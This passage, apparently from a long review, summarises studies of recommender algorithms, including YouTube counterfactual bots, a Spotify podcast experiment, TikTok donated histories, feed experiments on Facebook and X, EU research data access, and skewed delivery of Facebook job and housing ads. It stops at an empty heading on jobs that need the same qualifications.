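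Logs of heavy and light users are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) compared the range of categories each person saw with that of the median user over seven days. Active users' scores stayed stable, while people who watched fewer than three videos a day appeared increasingly narrow. This difference is weak evidence in recommenders' favor, because two videos a day can't cover many categories, whether the user or the algorithm picks them.

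Scripted accounts have the opposite weakness, because they record what the platform offers but not what a real person would have chosen. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a bot follows every recommendation and ends up with partisan videos, this doesn't prove that the recommender made its viewing more partisan. An otherwise identical person who ignored the recommendations might have watched even more partisan videos.

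### Replaying a real person's history

The method of Hosseinmardi and colleagues supplies the missing comparison by making several copies of one viewer:

1. The researchers take 120 consecutive videos from a real person's YouTube history.
2. Four bots, each signed in to a Google account with a cleared history, watch the first 60. They copy the person's viewing times and pauses at double speed, up to a limit, so YouTube has the same evidence about all four.
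3. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three stop imitating the person and follow rules. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar's first 30, and one picks at random from the home page's first 15.
5. The researchers subtract the partisanship of each rule-following bot's videos from that of the control's.

For a right-wing viewer, a positive gap means that the person watched more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations alone would have supplied.

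The histories came from a Nielsen panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Heavy consumers of far-right videos were rare, so the researchers oversampled them. They used 32 centrist histories and 93 far-right ones, which they divided into low, medium and high consumption. Some of the far-right histories probably belong to the same people, since the panel's 144 far-right histories came from only 90 viewers.

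Each video received its channel's partisan score, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Scores above 0.16 counted as far right. For centrist viewers, the control and the rule-following bots ended up with similar videos. For far-right viewers, the rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the control, and the gap was larger for viewers with a stronger preference for far-right content.

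In the researchers' statistical model, the gap for the bot that took the top sidebar video started at 0.029 and grew by about 0.003 for every far-right video among the first 60. A viewer with 30 such videos, and no centrist or moderately right-wing ones, would have a gap of about 0.12, or one and a half standard deviations. This is an average, and the model explains only about 5% of the variation between individual videos.

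The gap barely changed over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of a rabbit hole. YouTube also didn't seem to recommend too many far-right videos after someone watched several in quick succession. The real viewers went on to watch more of them, while bots that had the same history but followed recommendations got milder videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that these bursts reflect a change in what the person wants.

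A recommender that pushed everyone to the left would also make right-wing viewers' videos look more moderate. The researchers repeated the experiment with far-left viewers and found a similar result, so a moderating effect explains the results better than a leftward push.

But a recommender can steer a passive viewer toward moderate videos and still help a determined one find extreme ones. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video 10% of the time, while a person looking for one can pick one every time without searching. Chen and colleagues' data suggest that this matters, since people watching extremist videos often saw more of them among the recommendations.

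### How quickly YouTube forgets

In a second experiment, bots imitated far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist viewer's, however long the far-right history had been. For bots with the short far-right history, the home page also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. It changed more slowly for bots with the long history.

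The home page is the better test of what YouTube retains about a viewer, because the sidebar depends partly on the video that is playing. Real viewers may have to wait longer for their recommendations to change than these figures suggest. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days and switched all their viewing at once, whereas a person losing interest in a subject might still watch an occasional video about it.

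Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran the bots in early 2023, so the results can't show how YouTube behaved before it changed its recommendations in 2019. The study also leaves out viewing on phones.

### A randomised test on Spotify

A platform can answer part of the causal question without bots by giving randomly chosen users different recommendations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service.

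For two weeks in spring 2019, a row called "Podcasts to Try" appeared near the top of the app's home screen. Each user in one group saw ten podcasts that a neural network had chosen based on their music listening and demographic details. Each user in the control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country. The experiment therefore compared personalised recommendations with popular podcasts, rather than with no recommendations.

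| Effect of personalisation | All podcast streams | Streams from the home screen | Streams from elsewhere in the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of streams | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Diversity within each person's listening | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Diversity across people | +6.0% | +14.0% | No significant change |

Diversity within a person's listening is the entropy of the podcast categories they listen to, such as comedy or true crime. Diversity across people is how far each person's mix of categories is from the average mix.

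Diversity within each person's listening and diversity between people can move in opposite directions. Suppose four people each play one comedy podcast and one true crime podcast from the same popular list. If personalisation leads two of them to play only comedy and the other two only true crime, each person's listening becomes narrower while the differences between people grow.

A recommender can also broaden what each user consumes while narrowing what the group consumes. In an example from Holtz and colleagues, four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, until a recommender leads all four to consume A and B. Each user's range doubles, but the group no longer consumes C or D. The researchers cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that came closer to this pattern, in which individual diversity held steady or rose while overall diversity fell. They suggest that their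 own result differed because the two studies used different settings, algorithms and measures.

Spotify's result matches what Pariser feared more closely than most, since each person's listening became narrower and more distinct from other people's. The changes were modest in absolute terms. Streams rose from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users, and individual diversity fell from the equivalent of roughly 1.9 equally common categories to 1.7.

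The fall in individual diversity was measured only among people who played at least one podcast, so it is not a clean experimental result either. Personalisation increased the number of these listeners by 36%, which meant that listeners with and without it were no longer comparable. When Holtz and colleagues included everyone, diversity rose by 21%, because a person who plays nothing scores zero. They then estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever list they saw, and found a fall almost as large as the original. That estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between listeners. The measure of diversity across people has the same weakness, because it also excludes those who played nothing.

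The changes outside the home screen suggest that recommendations can influence what people look for on their own. A simpler explanation may be that people found a show on the home screen and later returned to it through search or their library. The effects also shrank quickly after the experiment ended, so two weeks of recommendations don't seem to have changed people's tastes for long.

The experiment had no feedback loop. Spotify calculated the recommendations once, in advance, and hid them as soon as a person played or followed a podcast. A single personalised list was enough to produce the narrowing, but the experiment can't show what happens when a system keeps learning from users' responses.

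### What donated TikTok histories show

On TikTok, outside researchers have had to rely on records that users requested from the company and passed on. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,000 videos from each of 220 people's histories. They counted a video as personalised if it had any of seven links to the person's past behaviour. For example, it might share a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos the person had liked or watched to the end, or come from a creator the person followed.

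A little over half the videos had such a link, but some links are coincidences. When the researchers shuffled the videos between users, 20% still had one. They therefore estimated that between 30% and 50% of videos exploit a person's known interests. If 20% of the unpersonalised videos have a link by chance, a true share $p$ of personalised videos produces a measured share of $p + 0.2(1-p)$. Setting this equal to 50% gives $p$ = 37.5%, which falls within their range.

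However, shuffling probably removes too much, because it mixes videos that people watched on different dates. During a football tournament, a fan of cooking might see several football videos in a row, and these would count as personalised even if TikTok was showing them to everyone. A link to past behaviour also doesn't show that the feed was narrow, since someone with 20 interests could have a feed that was both highly personalised and varied.

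People with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for those with the least personalised. Videos from creators they followed made up 30% of their feeds, compared with 2%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows drive personalisation. The comparison is partly circular, because the more videos a person likes, the more chances a later video has to match one of them.

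An audit that stops within the first thousand videos may also underestimate how concentrated a feed becomes. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, test accounts that liked videos at random got a wider range of topics at first, then a much more concentrated feed after about 1,000 videos.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, using viewing histories from 100 donors, each truncated to 160 days. It used a model that analyses each video's picture and sound, rather than hashtags, to sort the videos into 100 clusters, such as pets or make-up tutorials. On an average day, a person saw videos from about 52 clusters but spent half their viewing time on five. Over the whole period, the top five clusters took only about 22% of their viewing time, because about four of each day's top five changed the next day.

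The researchers describe this as a series of "micro-bubbles" within a varied long-term diet. Part of the pattern is chance. People in the study watched an average of 332 videos a day. Someone with no preferences who watched that many videos of equal length would spend 5% of their time on any five clusters chosen in advance, but about 11% on the five that happened to come out on top that day. That is far below half, but real viewing times are uneven, and a few long videos could easily put a cluster in the day's top five.

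Even if the micro-bubbles are real, the histories don't show whether TikTok or the user creates them. TikTok may show many more videos from that day's top five clusters, or the user may skip most videos from other clusters. Masood and colleagues report how many clusters TikTok offered and how users divided their time, but not what share of the offered videos came from the top five.

They also tested the common belief that liking a video immediately brings more similar videos. Across more than 83,000 likes, the ten videos after a like were less similar to the liked video than the ten before it. Likes may still have an effect, because people may tend to press "Like" at the height of a run of similar videos, and without the like the next ten might have been even less similar. Copied accounts, like those in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, could settle the question if one copy liked the video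 and the other didn't.

Donated records have practical limits too. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) notes that TikTok provides only the last 180 days of viewing, and only each video's start time. Researchers have to infer how long someone watched from when the next video began, so they may mistake time spent away from the phone for interest in the video.

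### When earlier recommendations count as the user's own taste

The control bot in the YouTube experiment replayed what a real person had watched, but that person had already been using YouTube's recommendations. Suppose 10% of the videos someone watched would have been far-right without recommendations, and years of recommendations raised this to 40%. If a bot with the same history then follows the recommendations and 25% of the videos it watches are far-right, YouTube would appear to moderate the person's choices by 15 points, even though its earlier recommendations had raised the person's far-right share by 30 points.

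The gap between the bots measures how the user's present habits differ from following recommendations blindly. That description is more accurate than "preference", the term Hosseinmardi and colleagues use. The gap is useful evidence against the idea that YouTube was steadily pushing its viewers to extremes in 2023, but it can't show how they acquired their habits.

The difficulty goes beyond YouTube. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes preferences and behaviour as causing each other, as they do in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. A recommender that learns from clicks can therefore change the taste it is meant to measure.

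*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes using past interactions to train a model of how people's tastes change. Researchers can then use the model to estimate how those tastes would have developed without the recommender and compare that with how they are likely to develop with it. This is the right comparison to make, but the result depends on the model, which nobody can check against people's actual tastes.

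Random assignment is a simpler way to account for the influence of past recommendations. Earlier recommendations may have influenced the tastes of both groups on Spotify, but they did so to the same degree, so the difference between the groups came from the new list. To measure how recommendations form tastes over years, a platform would have to assign people to different feeds when they join and keep them there. Spotify already excludes some users from experiments on its home screen for long periods, which shows that companies can keep such groups apart.

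### Access to platform data under Article 40

Outsiders' access to platform data has worsened in recent years. X ended its free data service for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that researchers need better access to check whether new protections for users work.

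In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act instead creates a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) explains that regulators can demand data, while "vetted" researchers can request it for their own projects. Researchers can also apply directly to a platform for data that is already public.

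The route for vetted researchers matters most here because it covers internal data. Applicants must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). Their project must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. National regulators decide who qualifies. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough.

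The Commission published detailed rules on data access under the Digital Services Act in July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the procedures, data formats and documentation they require. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) lists recommendations and algorithms among the subjects researchers can ask about. The systemic risks include harm to elections, minors and mental health, so a study of political feeds should qualify more easily than one of podcast tastes.

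By September 2026, the law covered about 25 platforms, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a lecture by the researcher Katrin Weller. Bruns's notes describe the access as "helpful, but not a perfect solution". The Commission had added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The YouTube, Spotify and TikTok studies described above collected their data before the new rules took effect.

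One dispute is over what data researchers are entitled to receive. The law never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering only predefined datasets that are aggregated and anonymised. Aggregated data would be of little use for separating the algorithm's effect from users' choices. If a platform reports only that boxing made up 60% of the videos it offered and 80% of the videos people watched, a researcher can't tell whether everyone slightly prefers boxing or a few people get nothing else. To find out, the researcher needs a record, for each person, of what the platform offered and what the person did with it.

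Even complete records would describe only the feeds people actually had. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but does not let them assign users to different feeds, so the most valuable data they could request may be the results of experiments that platforms have already run.

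## Whether a changed feed changes political opinions

To test whether a changed feed changes political opinions, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, then ask about their politics. Meta gave outside academics unusual access to experiments of this kind during the 2020 American election. Other researchers have since run their own without help from the platforms.

Most of these studies measure affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party than the other party. They usually use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. A feed could change either this gap or people's opinions on an issue such as immigration without changing the other.

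### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual ranked feed. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

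People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but about half as much uncivil content. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, partly replacing one recommender with another.

The chronological feed also reduced the share of Facebook posts from like-minded sources, from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from opposing sources, from 20.7% to 18.7%. In both feeds, posts from like-minded sources outnumbered those from opposing sources by about 2.6 to 1. Facebook's ranking therefore favoured sources with a clear leaning over moderate ones, but gave like-minded sources no extra advantage over opposing ones.

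None of this significantly changed people's affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge. In a related experiment, removing all reshared posts from Facebook feeds didn't change opinions either, though people knew less about the news as a result.

The ranked feed in these experiments differed somewhat from Facebook's normal one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which made it look better compared with the chronological one and may have hidden some harm that the normal ranking does.

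Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the filter bubble more directly in a study of 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For the treated group, Facebook ranked all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower in the feed. These sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. Opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources with no clear leaning gained even more.

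Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of the sample to about the 55th. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as conservatives or people with little political knowledge, but none of the 272 estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

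The treatment cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, but few of those posts were about politics. On a typical day, the average person in the control group saw 143 posts from like-minded sources, and the average person in the treated group saw 92. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. At that rate, three or four of the 51 like-minded posts removed each day would have been political. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because the participants saw more like-minded politics than most users do.

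Treated users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to react to any given post from the other side. This supports the sceptics, since users partly made up for the like-minded posts removed from their feeds.

For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only the removal of like-minded posts. They warn that adding such posts might increase polarisation more than removing them reduces it. They also can't measure what years of Facebook use had already done to both groups. The platform has also changed since 2020. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

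### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments on a video site built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos. The researchers altered YouTube's own recommendations to be either balanced or slanted, and just under 9,000 people chose what to watch from them. The experiments covered two political issues. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on people's attitudes in the short term.

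The experiments involved over 130,000 recommendations and 31,000 interactions with the site. That is about 14 recommendations and three or four interactions per person, a tiny amount compared with years of watching YouTube.

The researchers argue that the burden of proof now lies with people who claim that algorithms polarise. That is reasonable when the claim is that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. But they say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small vulnerable groups, which are what many critics now worry about. Ludwig and colleagues' experiment also provides contrary evidence, since their partisan news recommender polarised moderates' opinions.

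### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how hostile a feed was rather than its political balance. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X. A browser extension intercepted each person's For You feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

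In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics. Both changes lasted a week, and a control group in each experiment kept the normal feed.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up feeling 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both results are only just statistically significant, and either true effect could be as small as 0.2 degrees, but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which is reassuring. The changes also shifted the anger and sadness people reported while browsing by about four or five points out of 100, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

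Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The first experiment removed roughly 15 of the hostile posts, while the second added about four. If adding four posts matters as much as removing 15, Nyhan and colleagues were right to suspect that adding polarising posts has the stronger effect, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

The study shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. It doesn't show that X's ranking makes anyone more hostile than a chronological feed would, because Piccardi and colleagues compared the normal For You feed only with their own altered versions. They also surveyed people just one day after the experiment ended.

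In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique for much longer. They changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used these sites on a computer, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. For example, some alternatives favoured posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning, and another added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

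Together, the alternative feeds lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person only from the 50th to the 49th percentile. The gap in feeling-thermometer ratings between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. Two feeds had significant effects on their own, one that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and one that added news. Neither improved people's knowledge of the news.

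The effect might have been larger if the extension had worked on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But participants with the better feeds reported slightly worse experiences on social media.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the feeds that X itself offered. In 2023, users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users that July. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study, which 4,965 people completed.

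Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment then split the users of each feed into those who kept it and those who switched to the other, which created four groups.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
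| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised rejection of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump by 5.5 points and anti-Zelensky sentiment by 7.4 points. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

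Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

The effects of switching on and switching off seem to differ, though one being significant and the other not wouldn't prove that by itself. If the effects were equal and opposite, switching off would have lowered the index by about 0.12. Instead, the index rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

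People who switched the algorithm on ended up with views close to those of people who had used it all along. This would be expected if the algorithm shifts opinions once, fairly soon after people start using it, and most users had already gone through that shift. But people had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the similarity could also be a coincidence.

The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats changed little. The sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

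### What the two feeds contained

Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The researchers used a language model to classify each post's political leaning and the type of account it came from.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
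| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The algorithm tilted both groups' feeds to the right and slightly reduced the difference between them, contrary to what a filter bubble would do. Democrats' feeds became less one-sided, though about 91% of the political posts in them were still liberal.

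Unlike political posts as a whole, which show a tilt, posts from activists show signs of a bubble. X promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly, both for Democrats and for Republicans and independents. Morosini and colleagues also found signs of a bubble and a tilt on X.

Posts from news outlets fell by 58%, with liberal and conservative news falling about equally. This narrowed the mix of account types in the feed. If we apply the entropy measure to the shares of news, activist, entertainment, official and other accounts, it falls from 1.92 bits to 1.79, which is equivalent to going from 3.8 equally common types to 3.4.

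A Democrat who switched to this feed on X would see more conservative posts, more posts from liberal activists and far fewer news reports. This differs from Pariser's prediction that personalisation would hide the other side's views.

These figures compare X's ranking with the accounts people already followed, though the algorithm may have led people to some of those accounts.

### Accounts that outlast the algorithm

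Gauthier and colleagues use this influence to explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Suppose a woman who has always used the chronological feed tries For You. It shows her a conservative activist's post about crime, and she follows the activist. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will keep seeing the activist's posts. Most long-term users of the algorithm would have followed such accounts before the experiment began, so switching it off didn't remove those accounts from their feeds.

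The researchers tested this with 2,387 participants who shared their X usernames. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. There was no similar rise for liberal accounts. People who had switched it off kept following much the same accounts as those who had left it on.

The researchers also worked out what each person's chronological feed would have contained after the experiment. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would have had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological feed.

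This is good evidence that the algorithm's influence on a feed can continue after the algorithm is switched off. It is weaker evidence that the new accounts changed anyone's opinions, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to follow them. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, which is less than the change in opinions about Trump or Zelensky. People who already followed such accounts may have followed more of them, but posts in the algorithmic feed probably also influenced people directly.

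Opinions could also last even if people followed no new accounts. Someone who has come to see the Trump investigations as unfair may still think so after they stop seeing posts about them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could switch off the algorithm for all participants and ask a random half to unfollow the accounts they had found through it.

The explanation may also have come after the results. In the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), the team describes the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off as "very surprising at first". The explanation could still be right, but testing it requires a new experiment.

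### Why some experiments found effects and others didn't

The direction of the switch can explain the null result from the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues only took people off the algorithm, which had no effect on X either. Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation too, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, leaving Facebook lowered people's reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own standard of significance.

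Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from the like-minded friends and pages that people already followed, and opinions still didn't change, so the direction of the change to the feed can't explain their result. Removing posts can work, however, since Piccardi and colleagues warmed people's feelings towards the other party by moving hostile posts out of sight.

The difference between platforms probably matters more here. About half the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier's team collected were political, compared with about 7% on Facebook. The studies defined politics differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Changing a third of someone's Facebook feed may therefore affect fewer political posts than a modest change to an X feed. X may also differ because of its owner's preferences or the kinds of people who post there.

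The X and Meta findings disagree less when we compare the same outcome. Neither switching on X's algorithm nor the Meta experiments changed affective polarisation. X's algorithm did shift policy priorities and views of current events, which are probably easier to change than party loyalty.

The Meta studies were also less suited to finding a shift in one political direction, because they mostly measured whether people had become more polarised. If a feed moved everyone one point to the right, Republicans would move away from the centre and Democrats towards it, so average polarisation might not change. Nyhan and colleagues looked at liberals and conservatives separately and found no difference, but they had reduced like-minded posts for both sides, so there was little reason to expect such a shift.

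Affective polarisation did change when researchers targeted hostile posts directly. X's own algorithm also promotes activists, but it may not add enough hostility relative to a chronological feed to have the same effect. The two X studies also took place a year apart, and the later one ran in the middle of an election campaign.

The length of the experiments explains little of the difference in their results, except for the YouTube experiments, which were very short. Piccardi's team found an effect after one week and Gauthier's after seven, while the Meta experiments found none after three months. There is also no sign that effects build up over time, though no experiment has followed people for years. Stray and colleagues found a smaller change after up to six months than Piccardi's team found in a week, but the two studies changed feeds in different ways.

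The hardest explanation to rule out is that different kinds of people had chosen each feed on X. The algorithmic feed was the default, so everyone on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were older on average, more likely to have a degree (63% compared with 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the results held. But they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. People who had avoided the algorithm might react to it more strongly than most users would, in which case the 5.5-point shift would overstate its effect on the average user.

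Randomly assigning people to feeds when they join would avoid this problem. Researchers could instead turn the algorithm off for regular users until they have replaced many of the accounts they follow, then turn it back on for half of them.

Even these experiments would miss any effect that reaches both groups equally. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. If ranking has made politicians angrier, their posts are angrier in the chronological feed too. Comparing the two feeds would then understate the algorithm's effect. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to change the feed for a whole community, including the people who write the posts.

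## Whether advertisements reach some groups and not others

The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an online advertisement (targeting), and the platform chooses which of those people to show it to (delivery). The platform may show a job ad mostly to men even if the advertiser didn't exclude women, and the advertiser may never find out.

### How advertisers choose an audience

The simplest way to target people is by interest. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports that Facebook offered over 1,000 well-defined attributes and hundreds of thousands of looser ones. Some closely matched traits that American housing law protects. According to Tech Policy Press, a government complaint listed interests such as "Hijab Fashion" and "Hispanic Culture", along with the option to limit an ad to people classified as "Christian" or "Childfree".

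Advertisers can also upload a list of their customers, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them, a group it calls a lookalike audience. If a gym's customers are mostly men, the lookalike audience probably will be too, even if the gym doesn't specify a sex. After a legal settlement in 2019, Facebook offered a modified version called Special Ad Audiences. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, cite an audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues that found persistent demographic bias in both tools.

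Google proposed Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies follow people from site to site. The Chrome browser itself would use a person's browsing history to place them in a cohort with similar people, and websites would see only the cohort's label. Campaigners objected that this would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting, according to Fortune (2024). A payday lender, for example, could look for cohorts full of people in debt. Index Exchange's *What You Need to Know about Topics API, Google’s Replacement for FLoC* (2022) also mentions doubts about whether FLoC complied with European privacy law.

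Google dropped FLoC in January 2022 after trials and what *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox* (Goel, 2022) called "widespread community feedback". Its successor, Topics, replaced cohorts with about 350 readable interests, such as fitness. Each week, Chrome picked a person's top interests, and it gave participating websites one from each of the past three weeks (The Hacker News, *Google Drops FLoC and Introduces Topics API to Replace Tracking Cookies*, 2022).

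Topics also failed. Google decided in 2024 to keep third-party cookies, so advertisers had little reason to switch. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Topics would be retired, citing low adoption. About 13% of page loads used it when *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Xiao, 2025) set out a plan to delete it from version 150 of Chrome.

### How delivery skews an ad meant for everyone

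Whenever Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user does what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click for a warehouse job ad and targets equal numbers of men and women. The platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 6 cents when the user is a man and 4 cents when she is a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 cents, the job ad wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. Its audience is then 60% male, even though the employer targeted men and women equally.

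Competition can skew an ad's audience even if men and women are equally likely to click. Suppose an advertiser bids 5 cents to show an ad to anyone, in equal numbers of auctions for men and women. Other advertisers compete harder for women, so the highest rival bid is spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents for men and between 2 and 12 cents for women. The ad wins 50% of auctions for men and 30% for women, so its audience is 62.5% male. Doubling the bid would reduce the male share to 56%.

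Ali and colleagues saw a similar effect on Facebook when they ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience ranged from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones.

### Job and housing ads on Facebook in 2019

Ali and colleagues then kept the budget the same and varied the ad. They advertised 11 kinds of job at the same time to one audience in North Carolina, with five pictures for each job. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so they built the audience from voter records, taking white voters from some areas and Black voters from others. They could then infer a viewer's race from the viewer's location.

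Facebook showed the lumberjack ads to an audience that was 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for supermarket jobs was 85% female in the most extreme case, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Some of the housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was only 51% Black.

Much of the skew in who saw the ads came from their pictures. To test whether users' reactions caused it, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When they targeted all American adults, the audience was about 58% male for the hidden male images and about 44% male for the hidden female images. Users couldn't tell these ads apart, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images automatically.

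This result counts against the view that users are sorted mostly by their own choices. Women had not rejected these ads before Facebook started showing them mostly to men. The software had presumably learned from how other people responded to earlier ads, and this kind of pooling also fails minorities within a cohort. A woman who wants forestry work may not be shown an ad for it because other women ignored similar ads.

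### Jobs that need the same qualifications

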